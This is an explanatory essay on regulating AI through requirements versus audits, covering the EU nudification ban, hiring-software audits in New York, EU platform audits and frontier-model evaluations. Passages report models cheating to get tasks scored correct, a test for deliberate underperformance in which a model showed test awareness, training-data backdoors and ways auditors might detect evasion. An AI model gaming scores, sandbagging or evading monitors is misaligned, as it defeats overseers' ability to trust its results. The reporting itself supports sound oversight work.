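The best example for the requirements-first side is the EU's ban on "nudification" apps. The amended AI Act prohibits AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. A parallel clause covers child sexual abuse material. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, the ban has applied since 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

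The EU introduced the ban quickly. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, an analysis by the law firm Cuatrecasas, notes that the ban was not in the Commission's proposal of November 2025. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, added it in March 2026, less than nine months before it took effect. In the European Parliament's *AI Act*, Michael McNamara, one of the two members who led the Parliament's work on the law, calls it an "outright ban". When the ban began to apply, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, defended it as a matter of protection, saying that removing such images after the harm, or being transparent about them, was "not nearly enough".

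The forbidden result is easy to recognise. One explicit image of a real person who never agreed to it is enough to show what an app does, while estimating an impact ratio takes many decisions. No one has to decide how many such images an app may be designed to produce, either.

But the ban is this simple only for apps built to make such images. A provider also breaks the law if its system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards and making such images is a foreseeable and reproducible outcome that requires no significant technical modification. Under the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood. The preamble gives no figure, so if a tester made 1,000 varied attempts to get forbidden images from a general image generator and succeeded three times, an auditor would have to decide whether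 three was too many. The Commission's guidelines on the ban are only a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

Words such as "fair" and "safe" are much harder to define. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job that requires a licence, which 60 of the men and 42 of the women hold, and the software selects exactly those people. It has made no mistake about anyone, which is one meaning of "fair". But the impact ratio is 0.70 (42% divided by 60%), so the selection fails the 0.80 requirement and is unfair in another sense. To reach 0.80 without rejecting a licensed man, the software would have to select six women without a licence.

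Whether an AI system is safe depends on what it is compared with. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) suggests that a system should perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation. That is workable for reading medical scans, where regulators can count errors, but the paper acknowledges that most human activities have no generally agreed performance measures. Even with scans, someone has to decide which human to compare the system with. Software that misses two tumours in a hundred is safer than a radiologist who misses four but less safe than one who misses one.

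Even a clearly worded requirement has to be enforced. On 3 December, the day after the ban took effect, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU. One day is far too short to judge the law, but a requirement protects people only once someone detects violations and acts on them. Detecting less conspicuous harms than these may well require an audit.

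### When a limit becomes a target

Manheim and colleagues object that a numerical limit tends to become a target, citing "Shorrock's Law of Limits." If a rule caps an AI system's bias and compliance costs money, they argue, developers come under pressure to get as close to the cap as possible without exceeding it. They offer no measurements from AI, but the mechanism is plausible. Here is how it could happen among three imaginary vendors of equal size if a regulator set a minimum impact ratio of 0.80.

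| | Ratio before the rule | Ratio after the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor A | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Vendor B | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Vendor C | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The average hasn't changed, but women who apply through Vendor A are worse off and those who apply through Vendor C are much better off. Even in this bad case, the rule has eliminated the worst treatment, and many people would accept that trade-off.

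There is also reason to doubt that Vendor A's ratio would fall so far. If maintaining a ratio of 0.95 costs money, A could have saved that money by lowering its ratio before the rule existed, but something stopped it, such as demanding customers or the fear of lawsuits. Those pressures weaken only if people start to treat 0.80 as proof of fairness. Under the 1978 hiring guidelines, for instance, an employer that aimed for exactly 0.80 had no guarantee of safety. A regulator could also require every vendor to publish its ratio, which would let A advertise its 0.95, or could charge vendors a fee that falls as the ratio rises. Coglianese and Lazer note that market-based rules like this fee give firms with low compliance costs a reason to do better than average.

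A harder problem is that developers can improve the measurement without improving what it stands for. A vendor could raise its ratio by sending more women to interviews for jobs that the employer has already filled. An AI model can also learn the test itself. Manheim and colleagues warn that any public knowledge of a test's contents could compromise the test for systems retrained on recent public data. A regulator can publish the requirement and keep the test questions secret, but developers then lose some of the certainty they were promised, because they don't know exactly how compliance will be measured.

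Rules for auditors can go wrong in a similar way. Brundage and colleagues warn that if standards for frontier AI audits become too rigid, auditors may focus on completing checklists and miss the actual risks.

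## The case for setting rules on audits first

People who would set rules on audits first argue that society needs reliable facts about AI systems before it decides what to demand of them, and that those facts have to come from auditors who are independent, have enough access and report what they find. They can accept that a pass mark protects people in a way that a published number doesn't, but they doubt that anyone knows enough yet to choose the right mark. Rules on independence, access and reporting also stay useful when developers replace one model with the next. Where no outside requirement exists, auditors can still check what a developer claims about its own system.

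### Facts before pass marks

The hiring example shows why the order can matter. Suppose a regulator has to set a minimum impact ratio without any audits to go on. If most tools on the market already reach 0.95, a minimum of 0.80 would require less than most vendors deliver. If hardly any tool gets above 0.70, the same minimum would remove nearly every product from sale, and the regulator ought to find out first why the ratios are so low. The regulator could learn which situation it faced from a year of audits that all measured the ratio in the same way, and auditors could do that work before anyone had agreed on a pass mark.

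Manheim and colleagues write that audits should "provide transparency, not create requirements". Auditors might find that a system can help with a certain kind of abuse, or that it can't, and either is an acceptable audit result.

In their copyright example, auditors establish what a model's training data contained, and lawmakers decide what it may contain. Auditors can also check whether the developer tried to exclude work when its creators explicitly asked. These facts would be useful under almost any rule a legislature later adopted. If the law banned training on copyrighted work, the contents of the training data would show who was breaking it. If the law allowed training unless the creator objected, the record of creators' requests would matter most.

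Manheim and colleagues take the same approach to *red-teaming*, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. They think auditors should report whether it took place and what it covered, and lawmakers should decide whether to require it. They argue, in part, that a rule naming one method encourages companies to do that and no more. Under a general duty to be open about its methods, a company can use a newer and better one and say so.

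Somebody still has to choose which facts auditors collect, and that choice isn't neutral. If auditors look for copyrighted text but never ask how the developer treated the workers who labelled its data, the public will hear only about the copyrighted text. Manheim and colleagues want the people whom AI systems harm to have a say in what auditors examine. Deciding what to examine brings back some of the disagreement over values that the audits-first approach was meant to postpone, but the stakes are lower because adding a question to an auditor's list doesn't take any product off the market.

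### Rules that outlast a model

In less than a year, OpenAI moved ChatGPT from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and then added the ability to interpret and create images. Manheim and colleagues use this to argue that a standard written for one version of a system may be badly out of date by the next. New uses can also appear when the model stays the same. In early 2023, a program called AutoGPT combined several copies of a language model to pursue multi-step plans, which people had assumed text-only models couldn't do. No internal audit of the model had tested for that risk.

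Some rules for auditors don't refer to any AI capability, so they would have worked for GPT-3.5 and should work for models that nobody has built yet. Examples are that the auditor's fee must not depend on the findings, that the auditor must test the version customers use, and that the report must list what the auditor could not examine. Brundage and colleagues propose several rules of this type, including that lead auditors should own no shares in the company they audit and that people who move between AI companies and audit firms should observe a cooling-off period.

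Even these rules need some adapting to the AI industry. A financial auditor's independence typically comes into question when one client supplies more than 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. Brundage and colleagues think specialist AI auditors may struggle to stay under such a limit because so few companies build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems.

Without rules on reporting, an AI company can keep the power to block an auditor's conclusions. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. METR understood informally that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR changed none of its conclusions after the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information,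 so METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A rule on who controls publication would have removed that doubt for this model and every later one.

Test methods go out of date much faster than rules on independence or publication. The argument from durability is therefore strong for those rules but weak for test methods. Brundage and colleagues would keep the general goals of an audit stable and let auditors' practices change as AI does.

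### Examining how developers build a model

Manheim and colleagues want auditors to examine the development process as well as the finished model. They compare AI with drugs and nuclear power, where inspecting the final product isn't enough to tell whether it is safe. An attacker can tamper with training data to plant a behaviour that is imperceptible in the finished model, and a tester might ask thousands of questions without using the phrase that triggers it. An auditor who checks where the data came from and who could have altered it has another way to find the problem.

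A process audit could begin before training, when the developer writes down what it expects the model to be able to do. After training, the auditor compares the predictions with the results. If the model can do far more than predicted, the developer doesn't understand its own methods very well, which is worth knowing even if none of the unexpected abilities is dangerous. The auditor may also need to test the model during training, because new abilities can appear suddenly. After release, the auditor would look at how the developer watches for misuse.

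Manheim and colleagues would also have auditors survey employees about risks and examine what managers do with reports of safety failures. They would treat an internal record with no failures as a warning sign that the company may not be looking for them, since a careful company catches and records some itself.

They also want auditors to report faults that the developer has since corrected. Otherwise, a developer can patch the faults an auditor finds without the public ever learning that it submitted an unsafe system, and other developers lose the chance to learn from the mistake. The patch may not last either, since *fine-tuning* (further training on a smaller set of data) can reverse safety measures.

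Process audits depend on some requirements for the developer. An auditor can't compare predictions with results unless someone made predictions, or trace data unless someone kept records of it. These requirements are organisational, mostly about keeping records, and someone has to impose them before the audit or persuade developers to accept them. The audits-first position is easier to defend if it allows for a few such requirements than if it claims to need none.

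### Auditing a whole company

Brundage and colleagues give auditors two tasks, verifying a company's claims and evaluating its systems and practices. Auditors can begin verifying claims without any standards, but they need standards to evaluate systems and practices, even if these are only the company's own policies.

They want auditors to assess the company as a whole, because an auditor can be right about one system and wrong about the company's overall risk. They call this an *abstraction error* and describe four ways to make it:

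- The auditor examines the company's best-known product, while a riskier model is in use inside the company.
- The auditor tests a model, and the developer later loosens a filter or connects the model to a new tool.
- The model refuses harmful requests in a chat window but causes harm as part of a larger system that carries out many steps.
- The company protects its public product well but stores the model on poorly guarded servers, from which a thief could copy it and run it without safeguards.

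To avoid these errors, auditors would examine the company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models. They would state the conditions each conclusion depends on, such as the model version and the safety settings. If one of those conditions changed materially, the conclusion would lapse or drop to a lower status until the auditor reviewed it.

Not every audit can go this deep, so Brundage and colleagues define four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs). The costs below are their estimates, which they describe as very uncertain.

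| Level | Time and cost | What auditors see and do | A conclusion they could support | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Query several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off; interview key staff | In three weeks, they found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take skill to draw out; anything the company conceals |
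| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months; $1 million or more | See some of the model's inner workings; sample logs and decision records; repeat some of the company's tests | The company's test results hold up, and it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years; several million dollars a year | Have full access to all models; monitor continuously; examine any area of concern | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Sabotage of the monitoring equipment; collusion between several parties |
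| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Work in several independent teams; use tamper-evident logs; test the hardware; make unannounced inspections | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts at evasion | Completely new methods of evasion |

Suppose a company claims that it has not trained a large model in secret. At AAL-1, auditors would mostly rely on the company's word. At AAL-2, they would look at records of how it used its computing power, which could expose carelessness but probably not a determined attempt to deceive them.

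At AAL-3, the auditors would try to account for all the company's computing power. If its chips could have done 100 units of work in a year and its known projects used only 70, the other 30 might include a hidden training run that needed 20. The auditors couldn't confirm the claim until the company had explained the gap. At AAL-4, they would also check that the chips record their work correctly, and would destroy some samples to look for signs of tampering.

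Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year with some investment, and thought the two highest levels might be possible in 2027 if investment in them began soon. AAL-4 is for cases where the parties have strong reasons to distrust each other, such as an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

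None of the conclusions in the table requires an outside body to have decided how safe an AI system must be. But Brundage and colleagues don't believe that audits can do without such decisions for long. They call meaningful safety and security standards critical, and they note that existing regulations generally require companies to have some kind of policy but demand little of its content. They don't recommend a particular way to fill that gap. None of their eight recommendations sets out what an AI system must do, while several concern the supply, accreditation and oversight of auditors. In practice, this means setting rules on audits first and expecting requirements for AI systems to follow.

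### How rules for testers change the result

The best evidence for this side comes from cases in which the same model got very different results under different rules. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organization measures a model's *time horizon*, which expresses how difficult a task the model can handle. METR estimates how long a human expert takes to do each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software. It has the model attempt each task six times, then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time an expert would need. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is one half.

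Sometimes a model gets a task marked as correct without doing it, for instance by finding the hidden answers. METR uses software and manual checks to flag suspicious attempts, and human reviewers then decide whether to change the score. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), METR's estimate for GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model, fell from roughly 13 hours to about 6 once reviewers excluded successes that came from exploiting the scoring.

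"Excluded" can mean two things. Suppose a model attempts an eight-hour task ten times. The scoring software passes six attempts, but a reviewer finds that the model cheated in three of them.

| What the tester does with the three cheating attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Counts them as successes | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Counts them as failures | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Discards them | 3 of 7 (43%) |

METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much this choice can matter with a real model. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software.

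| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. If a legislature had already required extra safeguards for every model with a time horizon above 24 hours, without knowing how that horizon would be measured, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been exempt under METR's usual rule but covered under either alternative.

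Testers also have to decide how much work a model may do before they stop it. They usually set this limit in *tokens*, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. OpenAI describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, on a simulated computer network used for practice attacks. When AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest limit. A tester who had stopped at 10 million would have underestimated what an attacker with more money could do.

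Another AISI paper, *More compute, more capability*, supports the same conclusion. Raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million increased scores on software engineering tasks by about 25%. On cybersecurity tasks, the most capable models' estimated time horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 when the budget increased from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. This was an 80% time horizon, a stricter measure than METR's 50%. But on a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. Extra tokens seem to help most where a model can check its own work, so a single budget for all tests would be too small for some or wasteful for others.

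Supporters of system requirements could answer that all these rules are test methods, and that whoever writes a pass mark can also write the test method. That is a fair answer to the figures on cheating and token budgets. Those figures support the earlier point that a pass mark needs a test method, which both sides could accept.

That answer is weaker when the result depends on what the tester is allowed to see. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly if it understood that high scores might stop its release. The model still answered correctly, which was reassuring. But Apollo could also read the model's reasoning, and it found moderate or stronger signs that the model knew it was undergoing a safety test in 52% of these samples, compared with 0% of comparison samples. Without access to the reasoning, Apollo could have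 reported only the correct answers, and no choice of pass mark would have revealed those signs.

### Written rules for evaluations

OpenAI's playbook turns these lessons into advice about reports. Evaluators should first state what kind of claim they are testing. To find the most a model can do, they should give it the best tools and surrounding software that a capable user would have. To compare two models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same for both. To test safeguards, they should use the strongest attack that is credible for the adversary they have in mind.

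Evaluators should report the exact system they tested, the budget, and their checks for anything that could distort the score. A model may have cheated, seen the answers in its training data, refused to attempt a task, or faced a task that nobody could solve. OpenAI has a stake in how outsiders test its products, and it asks evaluators to run at least a baseline test of its models through its own coding software, Codex. Still, a reader who knows the budget and how the evaluators treated cheating can judge a result far better than one who sees only the score.

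In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union, completed its first guidance for outside evaluators. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* covers tests in which software, often another AI model, grades the answers. It builds on NIST AI 800-2, guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and refers readers to that document for more detail on most steps. It also draws on NIST for three aims for test design: comparable results, conditions close to real use, and reasonable cost.

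Much of the network's advice is specific. Testers often adjust their prompts to get the best performance from a model, and a common mistake is to do this with the same questions they use for the final score. The network recommends dividing the questions into separate sets. With 1,000 questions, a tester might use five to explore how the model behaves, 745 to improve the prompts and 250 only for the final result. The network also advises testers to keep full logs, compare a sample of the software's grades with human judgements, and look for signs of cheating.

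The network's guidance excludes the interpretation of results. Two institutes could both follow it, find that a model answers 62% of a set of biology questions correctly, and disagree about whether that is alarming. The guidance is thus close to a pure example of rules for testers without a pass mark. It also leaves out red-teaming and tests of how a model tends to behave, and it only partly covers AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. The GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol results came from tests of agents, so the rules are least developed for the kind of test that has produced the largest disagreements. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes plans for further guidance, particularly on agents.

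### When nobody has to act on the findings

Even with all the rules for auditors in place, the employer in the hiring example could keep using its tool after an auditor accurately reported the 0.70 ratio, and could advertise that it had an independent audit. The objection is that an audit with no pass mark may change nothing, or may even make a bad system look respectable.

Manheim and colleagues concede that auditing is not in itself a method of reducing risk. They say that where companies regard audits as hostile or pointless, knowing about a problem doesn't lead to a proper solution, and companies may deceive the auditor or make the smallest possible repair. In aviation and nuclear power, by contrast, a safety failure is also a business failure, so companies take note of what auditors find. Manheim and colleagues hope that AI companies will come to see safety the same way, but admit that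 the industry is a long way from doing so.

Their main reply is that audits give other people information they can act on. Regulators and lawmakers can use the findings to write better rules. Brundage and colleagues add that insurers could offer better terms to businesses that use audited models, and that governments could refuse to buy unaudited systems for sensitive work. They also point to tests by the British and US governments' AI institutes, which found safety problems that developers then addressed before release. The developers had volunteered their models for testing, and no public pass mark required the fixes.

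Supporters can also argue that mistakes are easier to correct when rules on audits come first. If a year of audits leads to no action, the next legislature can still use the findings. A badly chosen pass mark may last for years, because companies will have built their products around it. But this argument assumes that delay does little harm, and it harms the people whom a biased tool rejects during that year.

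How far the reply succeeds depends on who reads the audit and what they can do about it. An insurer can raise its price and a government can buy from someone else, but rejected job applicants didn't choose the software and can't switch to another product. The employer may never notice the good candidates it lost. New York City's law on hiring software is therefore a harder test of the reply, since it requires employers to publish their audit results but lets them keep using a tool whatever its ratio.

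## Whether audits are useful without a pass mark: hiring software in New York and online platforms in Europe

A New York City law requiring yearly audits of hiring software took effect in July 2023, and the largest online platforms in the European Union published their first compulsory audits in late 2024. Neither group of auditors had an agreed figure for an acceptable result. The New York law specified what auditors had to calculate but did not require a verdict, whereas auditors in the EU had to give one and work out for themselves how to reach it.

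### What auditors calculate in New York

Local Law 144 covers software that scores, ranks or sorts candidates for jobs and promotions in the city. An employer may use it only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the software. The city can fine employers $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law places no duties on vendors, mainly because many of them are outside the city's jurisdiction.

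The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The auditor bases these ratios on the share of each group that the software selects or, if the software gives scores, the share that scores above the median, the middle score of the whole sample. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) explain in *Auditing the Audits* that the ratios don't have to reach any particular level.

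The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. In slides for auditors, DCWP lists two types of violation: breaking the rules on using the software, and failing to give the required notices. Neither depends on the ratio, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

The median is a poor guide when employers interview only the top scorers. Suppose the software scores 100 men and 100 women, and 52 men and 48 women score above the median. The audit reports a ratio of 0.92 (48% divided by 52%). If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.33 (5% divided by 15%). Gerchick and colleagues therefore want auditors to measure disparities across the whole range of scores.

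Auditors also have a lot of freedom in choosing data. They may pool records from several employers that use the same software, so an audit may contain very little data from the employer that posts it. If there are too few real records, auditors may use test data instead. Gerchick and colleagues found one audit based on randomly generated scores, and another whose test data gave every group the same selection rate. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, auditors may also leave out particular time periods if they disclose it. In *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), one auditor said that a dishonest firm could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results".

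These are all weaknesses in the audit standard. A minimum ratio of 0.80 would not have fixed any of them, and would have given auditors' clients a stronger motive to exploit them.

### The search for published audits

In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University looked for audits as a job applicant might, for the study *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024). They checked 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They searched company websites, LinkedIn and Indeed profiles, and the researchers then verified the students' findings.

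| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without openings there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about employers of warehouse staff, for example.

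The study can't show that the roughly 95% of these employers without a published audit were breaking the law. An employer without one may not use such software, may use it in a way the law doesn't cover, or may be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this situation *null compliance*, meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

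Gerchick and colleagues searched for much longer, and by early November 2024 had found 116 audits in 44 reports. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. An industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, but much of that software may be outside the law's scope.

### What the published ratios leave out

In the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, while Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. Both figures can be true because one audit contains many ratios. With two sexes, seven racial or ethnic groups and 14 combinations, an audit can report 23. Nine out of 386 is 2.3%, and if every ratio independently had that chance of being low, about 42% of audits with 23 ratios would contain at least one low ratio. Gerchick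 and colleagues also had a later and larger sample.

The published audits probably make hiring software look fairer than it is. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Some thought many, if not most, tools on the market fall below four-fifths. Wright and colleagues' data are what one would expect if employers had withheld the worst results, though they can't prove that employers did.

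Missing information about applicants makes even the published ratios uncertain. Suppose the software selects 60 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.80, and another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women, the ratio would be 0.53 if the software rejected them all (48 of 150 women selected) and 1.09 if it selected them all (98 of 150).

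Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for real audits, 83% of which lacked the sex or race of some applicants. When they assigned all of these applicants to one group at a time, which they admit is unrealistic, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they instead spread these applicants across groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure was 28%.

Although the law set no pass mark, some auditors issued their own verdicts, and companies advertised that they had passed. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" its own standards even where it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

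### Employers' discretion

The low number of published audits has more to do with who decides whether the law applies. The law covers software that "substantially assists or replaces" a human decision. Under DCWP's rules, software does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors.

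Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties:

| | Weight of software's score | Weight of interview | Weight of experience | Covered by the law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 40% | 30% | 30% | Yes |
| Employer B | 30% | 40% | 30% | No, unless it uses the score to overrule other conclusions |

A rejected candidate can't see these weights, and the law gives candidates no formal way to challenge the employer's decision that it isn't covered.

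Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023 and read 46 public comments on the final draft of the rules. Several interviewees saw the definition as a loophole. In the comments, civil society groups often asked the city to remove the words "substantially assist", while industry commenters wanted the city to keep them, which it did. State legislators later proposed bills that, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips, would close the loophole and let applicants sue both employers and vendors.

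### Weak enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's first two years of enforcement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called the system "ineffective". DCWP relied mainly on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

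DCWP had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. DCWP has not agreed to investigate all of them.

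DCWP said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it refused to study why it receives so few complaints, or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has complained about. Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI, sells audits under this law and would gain from stricter enforcement, but DLA Piper's account matches theirs on the main findings.

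Better enforcement would help most against employers that publish poor audits, and less against those that have arranged their hiring so that the law doesn't apply.

### The missing pass mark

The law also set no minimum ratio, so employers with low ratios could carry on as before, and full compliance and careful enforcement would not have changed that. The law's supporters hoped that publicity would put pressure on employers and that applicants would avoid biased software. But trained students often couldn't find an audit in half an hour, and none of the reports that Wright and colleagues read contained enough explanation to help an applicant decide whether to apply.

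The federal four-fifths rule also served as an unofficial pass mark alongside the city's law. A published ratio below 0.80 could attract regulators or help a rejected applicant sue. The maximum fine for one violation lasting a whole year is $547,500 (365 × $1,500), and a discrimination case could cost much more. An employer with a bad result could reasonably decide that hiding the audit was safer than publishing it. The EEOC's vote to rescind the rule may weaken the incentive to hide results, but private lawsuits remain possible.

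A pass mark in the city's law would have put pressure on the employers that already published low ratios, and DCWP could have spotted a ratio of 0.70 more easily than a flaw in an auditor's method. But it would also have given Employer A a reason to cut the weight of the software's score from 40% to 30%, which would have taken it outside the law's scope. Wright and colleagues favour a minimum ratio, but they think the most important change would be to define the law's scope by the software's purpose, regardless of how much weight an employer says it gives the result.

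Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that the law led some employers to stop using the software even without enforcement, and one company told Wright and colleagues that it no longer used such tools for jobs in the city. Whether this helped applicants depends on how fairly human recruiters treat them, and the law does not require audits of human recruiters.

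### Who counts as an auditor

Groves and colleagues found that auditors disagreed about what their job was. Some only calculated the ratios, while others also advised clients on how to improve them, which several competitors saw as incompatible with independence. A few employers had another of their own departments do the audit and called it independent.

Auditors also had trouble getting data, because the employer pays for the audit but the vendor often holds the records. They described non-disclosure agreements that kept them from the data they needed. Some guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, which the city's rules forbid. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half its applicants were women.

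Groves and colleagues recommend standards of practice for auditors, and suggest a body like the PCAOB to oversee them. This is the best evidence from New York for setting rules on audits first. The city made audits compulsory with a formula and a short definition of independence, but without accreditation, a right of access or rules on sampling. It tested audits that had neither a pass mark nor much of an audit standard.

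### Online platforms in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act avoids New York's problem of scope, because the European Commission designates which platforms and search engines are "very large" and therefore subject to the Act's strictest duties. Article 37 requires each of them to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor's assessment of compliance must provide "a reasonable level of assurance", as quoted in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024).

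Unlike a New York auditor, an auditor under Article 37 must also reach a verdict. The article's text, reproduced in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), allows three: "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the verdict is "positive", the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable for them. The report goes to the Commission, which can take enforcement action.

Under powers in the Act, the Commission set rules for these audits in Delegated Regulation 2024/436, which covers auditors' independence and qualifications, audit planning and the content of the report. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* notes that auditors must analyse the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion before they choose their methods. Their evidence must be relevant, sufficient and reliable, but the regulation doesn't specify how much is enough.

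*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared four of the first reports to see how the auditors had checked the same three duties. The accounting firm EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and its competitor KPMG audited TikTok. All four audits followed the accountants' standard ISAE 3000.

| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
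| Let users change how the platform chooses what to recommend | Compared recommendations before and after a change of settings | Checked that the settings existed and were easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence on all the changes to the system during the year |
| Show no advertising based on profiling to users known "with reasonable certainty" to be minors | Stated that YouTube sorts minors from adults "with reasonable accuracy", but gave no figure | Accepted the age that users state | Did not examine how TikTok determines age |
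| Do not target advertising with sensitive data, such as health or political opinions | Checked that advertisers cannot select such categories | Pointed to advertisers' contractual responsibility for their data | Tested whether the system blocks advertisements with forbidden keywords |

KPMG also declined to give an opinion on TikTok's general duty to protect minors, because the Commission was already investigating the matter.

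### How the benchmark decides the verdict

The choice of benchmark can determine whether a platform passes. Suppose 1,000 of a platform's users are under 18, and 300 of them claimed to be adults when they signed up. The platform shows no profiled advertising to the 700 who gave their real age. An auditor who takes "reasonable certainty" to mean the stated age will find no violation. But if the platform's own software has identified 200 of the other 300 as probable children, an auditor who counts that as reasonable certainty could find 200 violations.

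Both auditors have described the platform accurately, but they disagree about what the law requires, and the regulation on audits doesn't settle the question. In the terms of ISAE 3000, the legal duty is not yet a reliable criterion. In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, a study of forensic DNA software, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) found that vague wording in an audit standard can cause similar problems.

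Solarova and colleagues noticed that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor admitted to gaps in the evidence, while the other platforms received positive ones despite similar difficulties. They worry that the system rewards auditors who are less candid. That may be right, but four reports from two firms are too few to establish it. KPMG may have been stricter than EY, or TikTok may have kept worse records. EY may also have described better evidence for its conclusions in confidential annexes, which the researchers could not see. Other early reports, including those on Snapchat and Pinterest cited in *Doing Audits Right?* (2025), might show a different pattern.

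The evidence can also be misleading. Solarova and colleagues cite a study in which TikTok explained 34% of its recommendations to certain test accounts with the words "You commented on similar videos", although they had never commented on anything. An auditor who relied on such explanations would have confirmed a false description of the system.

Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors create simulated users and observe how the platform treats them. An auditor might set up two accounts for 15-year-olds, have one watch football videos, and compare the advertisements each receives. This is a better test than reading a policy document, but it still needs a threshold. If football advertisements made up 12% of the advertisements shown to the account that watched football and 8% of those shown to the other, the auditor would have to decide whether the difference was due to profiling or chance.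 Solarova and colleagues say researchers have no agreed metric or threshold for this.

### What carries over to other AI systems

Systems that recommend videos and place advertisements are AI systems, so part of the European experience applies directly to AI audits. KPMG could not vouch for TikTok's recommendations over a whole year because TikTok kept changing the system. A chatbot's auditor would face the same problem if the developer updated the model every few weeks. Broad duties such as "adequate safeguards" would leave that auditor as much room for interpretation as "reasonable certainty" left EY.

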